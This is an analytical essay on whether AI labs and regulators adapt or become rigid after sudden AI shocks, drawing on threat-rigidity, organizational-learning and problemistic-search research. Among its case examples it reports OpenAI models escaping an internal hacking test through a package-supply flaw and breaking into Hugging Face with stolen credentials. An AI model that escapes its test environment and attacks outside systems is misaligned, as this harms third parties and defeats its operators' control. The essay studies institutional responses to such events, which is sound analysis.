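# Threat Rigidity and Learning in How Institutions Respond to Sudden AI Shocks

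## Sudden AI shocks, and how to tell adaptation from entrenchment

An AI shock is a sudden event involving artificial intelligence that an institution did not plan for. The most relevant institutions here are labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and the government bodies that oversee them. Both usually have to respond before they understand what has happened. Some adapt, meaning they come to understand the problem better and develop practices that fit it, while others become entrenched, doing more of what they already did with more force. Outsiders can easily mistake one for the other in the first weeks.

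### Incidents and capability surprises

AI shocks come in two kinds. An incident is when an AI system causes harm or acts in ways its operators did not intend. A capability surprise is when an AI system appears that can do much more than an institution expected.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, was a capability surprise to most of the companies, schools and governments that had to deal with it. Another came on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it would not release the model generally. The third example is an incident that OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21, 2026. During an internal test of hacking skill, OpenAI's models had broken into the AI-hosting platform Hugging Face, which had reported the break-in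 five days before OpenAI's disclosure in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drafts common terms for its member countries. Its *Name it to tame it* uses "incident" only for events in which an AI system leads to actual harm, such as injury or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and calls potentially harmful events "hazards". *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), also from the OECD, grades events by severity, up to an "AI disaster". A wider definition of incident suits the study of learning, because a lab can learn as much from a model that slips out of its operators' control and hurts nobody as from one that does damage. Capability surprises may fit neither OECD category. The release of ChatGPT, for example, unsettled many institutions that had suffered no harm from it.

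Incidents and capability surprises require different work. After an incident, investigators have to find the cause, notify the victim and usually close a security hole. A capability surprise means that a forecast was wrong, along with any plans, budgets or rules based on it, even though nothing has broken. A single event can be both, as the Hugging Face breach was. OpenAI treated it as a security failure and also as evidence that advanced models can find new routes into real systems without seeing the source code. What counts as a surprise also depends on the institution. Anthropic and many of its partners had worked with Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so they experienced the shock earlier than most governments did.

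### Opposite predictions

Research on organizations gives two conflicting accounts of how they respond to threats. The threat-rigidity thesis, which Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton put forward in 1981, holds that people and organizations under threat take in less information, centralize control and rely on familiar responses. A rival tradition holds that losses and disappointing results lead organizations to search for solutions, including risky and untried ones. *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* (George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2006) compares threat rigidity with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people take risks when they face losses, and notes that the two seem to contradict each other directly. If a lab's rival suddenly released a far better model, threat rigidity predicts that the lab's managers would centralize decisions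 and push the product they already know how to build, while the search tradition predicts that they would start trying new approaches.

George and colleagues proposed that managers' responses depend on the kind of loss they fear. Managers who fear losing resources, such as money, take risks and break with convention, while those who fear losing control keep to accepted routines. The paper's examples of the first response include a university that adopted new budgetary practices when its funding was in danger. Earlier studies had found only a moderate correlation (0.50 to 0.56) between managers' perceptions of the two dangers, so a manager can feel one without the other. The proposal is theoretical, and it leaves much unresolved for AI, since a sudden shock can threaten revenue and control together. Where managers cannot tell which danger they face, George and colleagues expected a mixed response,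 in which substantive and symbolic actions are taken separately and go in different directions. A single press release or order may therefore show only part of the response.

### Single-loop and double-loop learning

"Learning" is also ambiguous. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who worked on the subject together in the 1970s, defined it as the detection and correction of error and distinguished two kinds. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, illustrated the distinction with a thermostat set to 68 degrees. Single-loop learning corrects an error within existing goals and assumptions, as the thermostat does when it switches the heat on or off without changing the setting. Double-loop learning revises the goals and assumptions themselves, as if the thermostat could question its setting. In a real house, the occupants do that questioning, for example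 by asking why they are heating a room nobody uses.

Argyris thought that the overwhelming majority of learning in organizations was single-loop, and that much of it should be. A lab that finds a hole in its defences should patch it, but it can keep adding patches without revising the thinking behind them. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) describes organizations that store the lesson of each AI failure as one more prohibition or guardrail. To tell when that is not enough, it suggests checking whether the variables an organization already uses in its decisions can explain the failure. If they can, moving a threshold may be enough; otherwise, the organization has to start tracking something new. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, a safety checklist that covered direct internet access would have found no problem, because OpenAI's test environment had none. The models got out through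 a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied code packages to the environment.

Argyris also described a fix that made deeper learning harder. The top managers of a large newspaper treated one another as competitors, and most of them insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would solve the problem. He doubted it but helped them get the technical advice. A year later some errors had gone, but the more difficult ones were hidden inside the new system. High stakes seem to make such learning even harder. The reference article *Chris Argyris* quotes Amy Edmondson and Bertrand Moingeon's view that people's ordinary reasoning habits make double-loop learning all but impossible when much is at stake, which is also when organizations most need it. The same article cautions that Argyris and his associates did the vast majority of this research themselves,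 so the claim that nearly everyone reasons this way rests on a rather narrow base.

### Four tests

Four tests help to separate adaptation from entrenchment, though none of them settles a case alone.

One test is whether the institution gathered more kinds of information or fewer. Volume is a poor guide, because a crisis produces many reports, and managers can read them all without hearing from anyone outside their usual circle. Better signs are outside investigators, testimony from victims or critics, and a longer list of options under discussion. OpenAI widened its sources after the July breach by bringing in the security firm CrowdStrike and asking METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, to assess how its models had behaved. But a company can take in more information and still disclose little. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were demanding more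 details from OpenAI, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions on the ground that the investigation was still going on.

One test is whether decisions moved to fewer people during the shock and moved back afterward. Most organizations centralize in an emergency, because someone must have the authority to shut a system down, so whether they later reverse the change is better evidence than the centralization itself. Argyris described how control can get stuck at the top. Employees who expect unfair blame withhold or doctor the information they send upward. Senior managers, now less well informed, demand tighter monitoring and intervene more often, which makes employees more defensive still. An institution in that loop will keep its emergency arrangements long after the emergency, while its information gets worse. Applying the test requires knowing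 who could approve what before the shock, during it, and a year later.

Whether a response is new or reuses a familiar tool depends on what the institution did before, since a new name can cover an old practice. Labs had held models back long before Mythos. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages because it worried about misuse. Anthropic's use of the model it was withholding looks newer. The company gave access to a group of large technology companies and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

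One test of adaptation is whether the change lasted and the problem recurred less often. An institution has to meet both conditions, because a procedure can survive for years as a ritual that prevents nothing, and a problem can disappear through luck or because a lab stopped running the kind of test that exposed it. Incident counts mean little without knowing how many models ran how many tasks, and a safeguard that contained one model may not contain its successor. The AI cases are also recent. By early December 2026, less than five months had passed since the Hugging Face breach and about eight since the Mythos announcement. Reactor accidents, air crashes and bank failures have left decades of records, so they are much better evidence on this test than anything from 2026.

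### Speed, strictness, pauses and familiar threats

Commentators tend to judge a response by its speed or toughness, which reveal little about whether the organization has adapted. A fast response may come from an organization that had rehearsed for the event, or from one that defaulted to the action it had practised most. A tough response is also ambiguous. OpenAI wrote that it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" while it had the vulnerabilities patched. Accepting slower research suggests that the company took the breach seriously, but a company can accept slower research without changing its mind about anything.

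A pause is best judged by what people do with the time. Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview to develop safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. In October it opened three tiers of access to its most capable models for qualified security professionals. A pause with no such purpose may only let attention fade.

Familiar responses are criticized more than they deserve. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, which summarizes their 1981 paper, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton held that falling back on what worked before may be right when conditions change gradually. It does harm when change is radical and earlier lessons no longer apply. In *Organizing for Resilience*, Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) pointed out that "threat rigidity" had since become a pejorative term, which Staw, Sandelands and Dutton never intended.

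Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed both situations within about a week. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that on November 24 the agency described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September but said the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses. The old routine is right for such attacks, and organizations mainly need to carry it out faster and with fewer lapses. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) then warned that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The two messages are compatible, since the first concerned attacks already under way and the second concerned what the newest models make possible, but they call for different things from the same security team.

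It is hard to judge during a shock whether a threat is familiar, and research offers limited help. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis* links maladaptive rigidity to threats that are large, unforeseen and new. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than four decades of work and still called for a better understanding of when rigidity is appropriate. Many AI shocks also combine familiar and new elements. In the Hugging Face breach, the models used stolen credentials, an old problem with known remedies, but the attacker was a system undergoing a test at another company, and few security teams had a routine for that.

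### How labs and regulators differ

Labs and regulators can face the same shock under different pressures. Investors and rivals put a lab under pressure to move quickly, because a competitor can release its next model while the lab is still investigating. But the lab also holds the logs, the model and the engineers, so it can learn sooner than anyone else and change a setting the same day. It also has commercial and legal reasons to keep what it learns to itself. The executives who pressed OpenAI for details in July could embarrass the company, but they had no power to make it answer.

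A regulator has no market competitors. A legislature sets its powers and budget, courts can strike down actions that exceed those powers, and the press strongly influences which problems become urgent. Whether new rules follow an event depends on more than its size. Bracy (2026), in *AI risks are here*, reported a conference discussion in Dublin at which Simon MacDougall, a privacy and AI strategist at the data company ZoomInfo, compared past shocks, including the sinking of the Titanic and the Snowden surveillance leaks. "It's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation," he said, and he pointed to timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine. When these factors align, they open what political scientists call a policy window, a short period in which political attention makes new rules possible.

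Regulators also learn largely secondhand. At the same event, Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recalled that it took whistleblowers and internal company studies to produce enough evidence to act on social media. He expected people's private conversations with chatbots to be even harder to study.

These differences affect how much each test can show. An agency that reuses an old power may have no other lawful choice in the first months, so its reliance on a familiar tool is weaker evidence of entrenchment than the same habit in a lab, which is free to invent new tools. The persistence test is also affected, because a lab can drop a safeguard by internal memo, possibly without outsiders ever hearing of it, whereas a law usually stays until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. Since a law can outlast its usefulness, its survival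 is weak evidence that a government learned anything, and whether the problem came back is a much better indication.

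## How threat narrows information and centralizes control

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton described threat rigidity as a sequence that begins with a threat to something an institution cannot do without. Amabile and Conti (1999), who applied the thesis to a company cutting its workforce, define a threat as an external event or circumstance in which people, groups or organizations see harm coming to their "vital interests". A lab's vital interests might be its revenue, its chip supply or the trust of its largest customers, while a regulator's might be its budget, its legal powers or its standing with the legislature. By this definition, an event that seems enormous to outsiders is not a threat to people who expect to come through it unharmed.

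### From threat to the practised response

Threat leads managers to restrict information and tighten control, more or less together. Boon, Wynen and Verhoest (2023), in *Do reputational threats influence the rigidity of US agencies?*, offer a plausible explanation. Threats bring uncertainty and anxiety, and managers relieve both by focusing on what they can control. They centralize decisions, formalize procedures and press employees to follow directions. They also become reluctant to ask staff for ideas, because each one adds uncertainty, and they limit what they tell staff so that everyone acts alike. The organization is then likely to use its dominant response, the action it has practised most.

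Suppose a lab's model breaks into another company's servers. The chief executive forms a group of five, which meets twice a day and hears mainly from the head of security. The group orders more of the remedy it knows well, which is training the model to refuse a type of request. An engineer two levels down suspects the fault lies in how the lab builds its tests. She would have raised this at the old weekly meeting, but the executives cancelled it to save time. Nobody has been careless, but a small group hears less, so it finds few reasons to bring anyone else in.

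### Evidence at three levels

The 1981 paper reported no new data. According to Psych Safety, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton drew its argument from existing research on individuals, groups and organizations, and the strength of the evidence varies considerably across these three areas.

For individuals, they relied on stress experiments, most from the 1940s and 1950s. In one experiment of that era, a psychologist gave people false and hurtful interpretations of their answers to an inkblot test, and they then did worse at abstract reasoning. Experiments like this can establish cause and effect because the researcher decides who is put under stress. But a person struggling with a puzzle is in a very different situation from a board deciding whether to withdraw a product.

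The evidence for groups came from research on cohesion and conformity, and the evidence for organizations came from studies of crisis and retrenchment. Nobody can assign crises to companies at random, so the organizational studies have trouble separating the effect of a threat from the effect of whatever caused it. *Group Decision Making Under Stress* (Driskell and Salas, 1991) cites a 1940 historical analysis by Hertzler, who found that practically every dictatorship in his sample had followed a period of stress or emergency. This is not strong evidence that threat centralizes control, because a sample of dictatorships leaves out the emergencies that passed without producing one.

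Staw, Sandelands and Dutton conceded that "threat" and "control" have overlapping but not equivalent meanings across the literatures they combined, which made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. Psych Safety treats the parallel between individuals and organizations as well argued but not demonstrated, and that seems right. A frightened person's narrow attention resembles a threatened company's short list of options, but the resemblance does not show that one produces the other.

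### Who gets the blame

The thesis predicts rigidity in groups only under certain conditions, which later writers often forget. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton predicted that if members attribute the threat to an outside source and think they can prevail, they will draw together, support their leaders and press one another to agree, while ignoring unusual solutions and playing down dissent. If members blame their own deficiencies or do not expect to win, the thesis predicts that cohesion will fall, leaders will lose support, dissent will appear and control will loosen.

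For AI shocks, this suggests that capability surprises and incidents may affect a lab differently. A rival's new model is an outside threat, and staff who think they can catch up should rally behind management. When a lab's own model causes harm, outsiders are harder to blame, so the thesis predicts more argument and weaker leadership. But managers have some choice about where to place the blame. If they point to a flaw in a supplier's software and say little about how they designed the test, they present an internal failure as an external threat. They can then expect unity and the silence that tends to come with it. A lab whose staff quarrel may be better able to learn from an incident than a united one, although quarrels can also mean that the lab is falling apart.

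Some experimental evidence supports the prediction about cohesion. In *Anticipatory Threat Mitigates the Breakdown of Group Cooperation*, 105 people in groups of three decided how much to contribute to a common good while facing the threat of electric shocks. They did less free riding than people who faced no threat.

Groups that cooperate can still judge badly. Rempel and Fisher (1997), in *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict*, found that groups solved problems worse when perceived threat rose sharply, whether their cohesion was stable or rising. Irving Janis had attributed bad decisions to cohesion in his theory of groupthink, which holds that members of close-knit groups put agreement first. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton noticed that every case Janis used featured an external threat, so threat might have triggered the bad decisions. They also cited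 an experiment in which greater cohesion had not harmed decisions, contrary to Janis's prediction. Rempel and Fisher's data partly support both explanations, since groups with high and rising cohesion also solved problems worse regardless of how much the threat had grown. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) described the evidence for groupthink as mixed "at best".

### When falling back on habit works

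Rigidity helps mainly when the threat is familiar, because the organization probably developed its dominant response for that kind of event. A security team that discovers a stolen password, for example, should reset it, check the logs and lock the affected accounts, since discussing alternatives would give the thief more time. Centralization can also help. Driskell and Salas note that Staw, Sandelands and Dutton considered it adaptive against external threats because it gives responsibility to the people most central to the organization's values and goals.

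After a radical change, the narrowing of information cuts off the reports that would have shown the old lessons to be out of date. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton called rigidity two-edged because it increases both an organization's chance of surviving and its chance of dying. That makes sense if rigidity means putting nearly everything into one response, because the organization can then act quickly and fully when the response is right but has little left to try when it is wrong.

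The familiarity condition makes the thesis hard to test by results, because either outcome for a rigid organization can seem to fit if survival is attributed to a familiar threat and collapse to a new one. A fair test has to classify the threat before the outcome is known. Institutions responding to a threat must also classify it before they know the outcome, and the thesis implies that they are likely to mistake a new threat for a familiar one because they consult fewer sources and rely on prior beliefs.

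*Reexamining threat rigidity* (Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede, 2009) argues that organizations can reduce the harmful kind of rigidity. One method it recommends is crew resource management, which trains flight crews to share information and to question a captain who may be making a mistake.

### Laboratory tests

Experiments since 1981 have tested narrowing and centralizing directly, with mixed results. In one, 27 three-person teams worked on a complex planning problem, and some believed that the oxygen level in the room might drop, though it never did. Automated recordings and questionnaires showed that the threatened teams processed less information, held fewer discussions and had more controlling leaders. Members also coordinated less and gave one another less support. These results closely match the thesis, but the sample was small.

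Driskell and Salas got a different result with 78 male students at a US Navy technical school. Each student worked with a partner whom he saw only on video, either a lieutenant who outranked him or a seaman whom he outranked. For each of 25 slides, the student judged which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white, saw his partner's choice and then gave a final answer. The researchers had selected slides with no evident right answer and arranged for the partner to disagree on most of them, so the student had little basis for his final answer except his opinion of his partner. Students in the threat condition expected tear gas to enter the room, as in a training drill they knew and disliked. They also believed that only their own final answers would count toward the team's score.

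Students who outranked their partners kept their own answer in 73% of disagreements under normal conditions and in 60% under threat. Among students whose partners outranked them, the figure fell from 57% to 41%. Both groups became more willing to accept their partner's view, by about the same amount. If threat centralized authority in small groups, the higher-ranking students should have become less willing to do so.

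The experiment counts against the idea that frightened leaders stop listening, but it tests only part of the thesis. Each student always made his own final decision, so the experiment could not show whether threat centralizes authority. A changed answer is also ambiguous, because a nervous person who no longer trusts his eyes may copy whoever is there rather than weigh more information. The teams that feared losing oxygen were more like an institution in trouble, because they had to talk to real colleagues and divide up real work.

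The earlier studies that Driskell and Salas review agree more about subordinates than about leaders. Hamblin reported in 1958 that group members were more likely to accept a leader's suggestions under stress. Torrance also saw members of military teams defer more, but their leaders felt more need to ask for other people's judgments. Lanzetta found in 1955 that four-person groups under stress sought more opinions and competed less for leadership. Deference can have severe consequences. In a 1971 study, airline captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during a simulated landing approach, and a quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer failed to take over.

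Research on public bodies suggests that employees may also withhold information from leaders to protect themselves. Boon and colleagues cite work linking this "defensive silence" to repeated reorganizations. After an incident, a lab director may therefore have to ask employees for bad news rather than wait for them to bring it.

How people interpret a situation seems to matter too. In *Coping with intragroup conflict*, De Wit, Jehn and Scheepers (2012) compared people who experienced disagreement during group decisions as a threat with those who experienced it as a challenge. One of their studies used cardiovascular measurements to tell the two apart. People who felt threatened were consistently more rigid. The same heated meeting about an AI incident might make one participant less open to other views while stimulating another's thinking.

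### Reputation and rigidity in 34 US agencies

Most research on threat rigidity looks at acute crises, but Boon and colleagues studied what happens to government agencies when their reputations decline or fluctuate over several years. Their data cover 34 US federal agencies from 1998 to 2010, with 332 yearly observations, and are the best evidence available on public agencies.

Luca Bellodi, a political scientist, produced the reputation scores by analysing more than 4.5 million speeches by American and British legislators. According to Bocconi University, he used word embedding to estimate how likely an agency's name is to appear in the same contexts as words that signal a high or low reputation. He checked the American scores against newspaper articles, opinion data and critical events in the agencies' histories.

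Boon and colleagues derived two measures of threat from these scores, each covering the current year and the previous two. A reputation was worsening if it was lower at the end of the three years than at the start. Turbulence was the standard deviation of the three scores, or how widely they spread around their average. An agency that Congress admired one year and attacked the next could have a turbulent reputation that was not worsening, while one that lost a little esteem every year would have a worsening reputation with little turbulence. Boon and colleagues measured rigidity using surveys of the agencies' own employees.

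Boon and colleagues predicted each agency's rigidity from its rigidity in the previous two years, the calendar year, and the two measures of threat. This in effect tested whether agencies with reputational trouble became more rigid than expected from their recent past. Comparing reputation with rigidity directly would prove little, because rigid agencies may earn bad reputations. Since the method required earlier values, only 261 observations could be used.

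Including past rigidity creates a further difficulty. Some agencies are always more rigid than others, for reasons no one has measured. Those reasons also affected last year's score, so an ordinary regression gives the score credit that belongs to the hidden reasons. Subtracting each agency's average removes the permanent differences but still leaves some bias. Boon and colleagues therefore preferred a method called system GMM. It analyses yearly changes as well as levels, and uses older data to stand in for the values that would otherwise distort the estimate. The result was roughly this:

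Rigidity this year = 1.705 × rigidity last year − 0.726 × rigidity the year before + 0.882 × turbulence + 0.062 × worsening + an adjustment for the calendar year

The variable "worsening" is 1 for an agency whose reputation had declined and 0 for any other. Reputational worsening and turbulence both raised rigidity, and both effects were statistically significant under all three methods. The estimates stayed between 0.062 and 0.074 for worsening and between 0.62 and 0.88 for turbulence.

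The equation also implies that the effect grows over time. One year of worsening immediately adds about 0.06 to an agency's rigidity. If nothing else changes, the agency is about 0.11 more rigid after one year than it would have been, and 0.14 more after two. The scale has no natural unit, so these figures are better evidence of the effect's direction and persistence than of its practical importance.

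Boon and colleagues found that the effects of a worsening reputation and a turbulent one added together, although they had expected agencies with both to show more rigidity than the sum of the two. Turbulence was also associated with more rigidity when an agency's reputation was stable or improving over the three years. The researchers suggest that praise can be stressful because it creates expectations that are hard to keep meeting. The finding on turbulence may be particularly relevant to bodies that oversee AI, since a new model can change what legislators want from them within weeks.

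### What the employee surveys can show

In *Measuring Agency Attributes with Attitudes Across Time*, Bertelli, Mason and colleagues (2013) combined answers from several surveys of federal employees into comparable scores for 71 agencies. Employees reported whether they felt encouraged to find better ways of doing things, whether their organization rewarded creativity, how much flexibility they had and how satisfied they were with their involvement in decisions. The researchers used these answers to measure autonomy, job satisfaction and intrinsic motivation, and did not mention rigidity. Boon and colleagues reversed their data, apparently the autonomy scores, so that a low sense of autonomy counted as high rigidity.

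Employees are well placed to report whether they have room to try something new, but they are less likely to know how many sources their agency's director consulted or whether an approval that once needed two signatures now needs five. Boon and colleagues say they studied rigidity as an outcome and left the process to others. Morale could also explain part of the result. The researchers cite an argument that hostile attention from Congress demoralizes agency staff, and demoralized people may give gloomier answers about decisions at work even if no manager has centralized anything.

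The survey questions also come from only eight of the thirteen years, with none from 2001 to 2003, 2007 or 2009, yet 18 of the agencies have a score for every year. The statistical model that combined the surveys presumably filled in the missing years, and estimates made that way tend to resemble those for neighbouring years. Some of the persistence in the equation may therefore come from the model rather than from the agencies.

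Cause and effect remain uncertain. Boon and colleagues accept that rigidity is as likely to damage an agency's reputation as a damaged reputation is to cause rigidity, but they assume in their preferred calculation that unexplained changes in rigidity do not affect reputation. The three-year window also includes the current year, so some of the reputational trouble may have occurred at the same time as the rigidity, not before it.

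They addressed this with a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one variable help predict another. The result supported their interpretation (p = 0.029), but the test requires unbroken records, and only 18 agencies, mostly large cabinet departments, had them. The test left out the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Trade Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agencies that most resemble a specialized AI regulator.

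Politics may also explain the effect. Bocconi University reports that legislators from the governing party tend to speak more favorably of agencies than the opposition does. A new president therefore changes which members of Congress are inclined to praise an agency. The president also appoints new people to run it, and they may centralize for their own reasons. Adjusting for the calendar year removes influences that affected all agencies equally, but a change of president may affect the Environmental Protection Agency far more than NASA. Boon and colleagues also say the effect is particularly likely to appear in US agencies, because they are unusually visible and both Congress and the president can control them. Agencies in other countries may react less.

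The study is good evidence that reputational trouble and a tighter working climate occur together in US agencies, and fairly good evidence that the trouble often comes first. It is much weaker evidence that managers caused the tighter climate by restricting information and taking control.

### Companies that fear losing knowledge or markets

A recent study of companies separates cause from effect better, because the threat came from the courts. Under the inevitable disclosure doctrine, a US court can stop an employee from joining a rival on the ground that the employee would inevitably reveal trade secrets there. Where a state rejects the doctrine, companies face a greater risk that their researchers will leave and take valuable knowledge with them. Fourteen states rejected it at different times, and *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism* (2025) used those differences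 to study publicly listed US manufacturers between 1991 and 2015. It found that the threat reduced "R&D dynamism", roughly how readily a company changes its research and development.

The reduction was greater in companies that faced more competition and smaller in those with more financial slack or a greater ability to absorb outside knowledge. AI labs also depend on researchers who can take what they know to a competitor, so the finding is relevant to them, although the manufacturers in the data included no AI labs.

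Rigidity is one explanation, but a calm manager might have made the same decision. An experiment is worth less to the company that paid for it if an employee can take the results to a rival, and the loss is greatest where competition is strongest. Even the result for financial slack is ambiguous, because a rich company can pay its researchers to stay. We would need to know how the companies reached their decisions to tell whether they acted from fear or calculation.

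In *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, Furr and Snow studied the whole carburetor industry over twenty years as a new technology threatened to replace carburetors, which mix air and fuel in older car engines. The threatened companies produced an unexpected burst of innovation rather than freezing, and Furr and Snow call this burst a "last gasp". Such a burst can displace the new technology or merely give the older companies false hope. The finding fits the search tradition, in which companies take more risks when they fall below target, but it does not rule out rigidity. A company can greatly improve its carburetors while remaining a carburetor company, a possibility that Clark Gilbert's distinction between changing resources and changing routines helps to describe.

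### Which threats count

DeBode and colleagues complain that researchers widely use threat-rigidity theory but neglect its assumptions and core arguments. Their complaint is understandable, because studies have treated tear gas, critical speeches in Congress and a change in employment law as threats, and have measured rigidity through research activity, employees' sense of autonomy and answers about checkerboards. When the results disagree, the theory may be wrong, or the studies may have examined different things.

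DeBode and colleagues want researchers to specify which kinds of threat produce rigidity and under what conditions the effect appears or disappears. The old distinction between external threats and internal faults would be a good place to start, because an AI incident can be either, depending on whom people blame. DeBode and colleagues also call for methods that track rigidity over time and across individuals, groups and organizations.

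For an AI lab, that would mean tracking who has the authority to approve releases, whom they consult, and how free staff say they are to object.

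## When shortfalls trigger search instead, and what spare resources change

Eighteen years before the threat-rigidity thesis appeared, Richard Cyert and James March described companies that respond to bad results by searching for solutions. They called this behavior problemistic search in their 1963 book, a founding work of the Carnegie School. The search begins when performance falls below the organization's aspiration level, the level it regards as satisfactory.

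*Structuring the situation* (Greve, 2023) describes how an organization gives a manager a numerical goal and checks the result at intervals. If the result reaches the aspiration level, the manager leaves things alone, because nobody has enough attention to improve everything at once. If it falls short, the manager looks for alternatives, first close to the problem and to current practice, and further away only if nothing nearby works. The manager considers the alternatives one at a time and stops at the first that seems good enough, a model of search that Cyert and March themselves called simple-minded.

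Suppose a lab's coding assistant starts losing customers to a rival. Managers might first cut the price, which they can do in a day. If customers keep leaving, the managers might retrain the model on more code. They would wait until that failed to ask whether customers still want that kind of assistant.

At first, this search looks a lot like threat rigidity, since managers start with what they know in both accounts. If the first remedy fails, Cyert and March would expect managers to look for less familiar ones, while Staw, Sandelands and Dutton would expect them to apply the old remedy harder. A lab's second and third attempts after an AI shock should therefore be better evidence than its first of which account fits.

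Search also depends on someone noticing a shortfall. Greve points out that when organizations turn a broad goal into a number, managers tend to focus only on the number. A lab that tracks revenue and test scores will notice a rival's better model within days. An incident that hurts nobody may not change any figure that managers watch, and in that case the theory gives no reason to expect a search. Well over 200 studies have tested the theory, mostly using return on assets, a measure of profit. They show that profitability can act as a "master switch" that sets off changes across a company. If labs work the same way, an incident that drives customers away should produce a much wider search than an equally dangerous one that doesn't.

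### How the aspiration level moves

An aspiration level changes with experience. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, calculated it for a group of Japanese shipbuilders with a standard formula:

new aspiration = a × old aspiration + (1 − a) × latest performance

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. A high value means managers hold on to their old standard, and a low value means they quickly accept the latest result as normal.

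A hypothetical lab is satisfied when its models refuse 90% of dangerous requests in testing, but its newest model refuses only 70%. If a is 0.9, the aspiration level falls to 88%, and a second result of 70% the next year is still 18 points short. If a is 0.1, the aspiration level falls to 72%, and the same second result is only 2 points short. Safety is the same in both cases, but in the second the lab has almost no shortfall left to prompt a search.

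Audia and Greve tested different weights for the previous standard and found that 0.1 for return on equity and 0.3 for return on assets best fitted the shipbuilders' behavior. The latest year therefore counted for 90% of the new standard for return on equity and 70% for return on assets, which means these companies adjusted quickly. A safety standard need not move as quickly as a profit target, particularly if the lab has published it and outsiders would notice a change.

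Managers can also compare their company's performance with that of others. Audia and Greve measured this social aspiration level as the average performance of the other companies in the same year. In a capability surprise, a rival's new model raises the social level but not the historical one. A lab could then have the best year in its history and still be behind, which its managers would miss if they looked only at their own past.

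The shipbuilders compared themselves mainly with their own past. How they compared with other shipbuilders had no clear effect on their investment, possibly because their yards differed so much that managers saw their own company as a special case. Greve had found that comparison with peers strongly affected radio stations, which are more alike. AI labs are probably more like the radio stations, since they sell similar products and outsiders rank their models on the same tests.

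### Taking risks to escape a loss

Cyert and March explained why a disappointing result makes managers search for a solution. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, explains why managers might accept a risky one.

In one of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, people chose between a certain loss of 3,000 and a gamble with an 80% chance of losing 4,000 and a 20% chance of losing nothing. The gamble loses 3,200 on average, yet 92% of people preferred it. When the same amounts were gains, 80% took the certain 3,000. People judge an outcome against a reference point, often the status quo, and each further loss hurts a little less than the one before. To someone who already expects to lose 3,000, losing another 1,000 adds relatively little pain, so the chance of losing nothing seems well worth the risk.

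Researchers on organizations treat the aspiration level as the reference point. Managers see a company below that level as already losing, so prospect theory predicts that they will accept risks they would refuse in a good year. But applying findings about people to companies is a large step, and the gamblers also knew the odds. George and colleagues cite William Ocasio's argument that prospect theory deals with risky but well-specified choices, while threat rigidity deals with situations in which nobody knows the probabilities. Managers usually don't know the probabilities after a sudden AI shock.

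Managers sometimes behave differently from the people in the original experiments. *Opportunities, Threats, and Strategic Choice* (2025) describes an online experiment with 95 managers at Norwegian companies. Each picked at least two outside changes that their company had faced, such as new technology or competition, and then decided whether to alter the business model under various odds of gain and loss. They took more risk when they stood to gain than when they stood to lose, as threat rigidity predicts. The decisions were realistic, but the money was imaginary, and only about a quarter of the 385 managers who received the survey gave usable answers.

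An older study suggests that results differ depending on whether the possible losses are survivable. In *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980) tested 224 managers from the United States, Canada and Europe. When the possible losses were survivable, 71% took risks to escape a below-target return. The researchers then introduced ruinous losses for 75 of them, who were still below target, and 64% of that group switched to avoiding risk.

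### Whether managers watch the target or the survival point

In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), James March and Zur Shapira built this difference into a general account of how managers take risks. They argued that managers choose mainly by attending to critical targets, not by weighing an average return against its variance as textbook decision theory recommends. The managers they interviewed thought risks were easier to justify after missing a target, as prospect theory would suggest. The same managers thought risks were more acceptable when the company had plenty of assets, because they could then fail without losing control of its future.

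In 1992 March and Shapira turned these observations into a model with two reference points: the aspiration level and the survival point, at which performance or resources are so low that the organization fails. Managers attend to one at a time. When performance declines further, they take more risk if they are focused on the aspiration level, because they see a gap to close, and less if they are focused on the survival point, because they see a step toward failure.

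The model depends on whether managers focus on their target or their survival point. Audia and Greve proposed that they focus on whichever is closer to current performance. The table applies that rule to three invented labs, each with a revenue target of $10 billion a year and a survival point of $4 billion, below which it could no longer pay its bills.

| Invented lab | Annual revenue | Distance from target | Distance from survival point | Likely focus | Expected response to a small further fall |
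|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $12 billion | $2 billion above | $8 billion above | Target, already met | Little change |
| Birch | $9 billion | $1 billion below | $5 billion above | Target | More risk |
| Cedar | $6 billion | $4 billion below | $2 billion above | Survival | Less risk |

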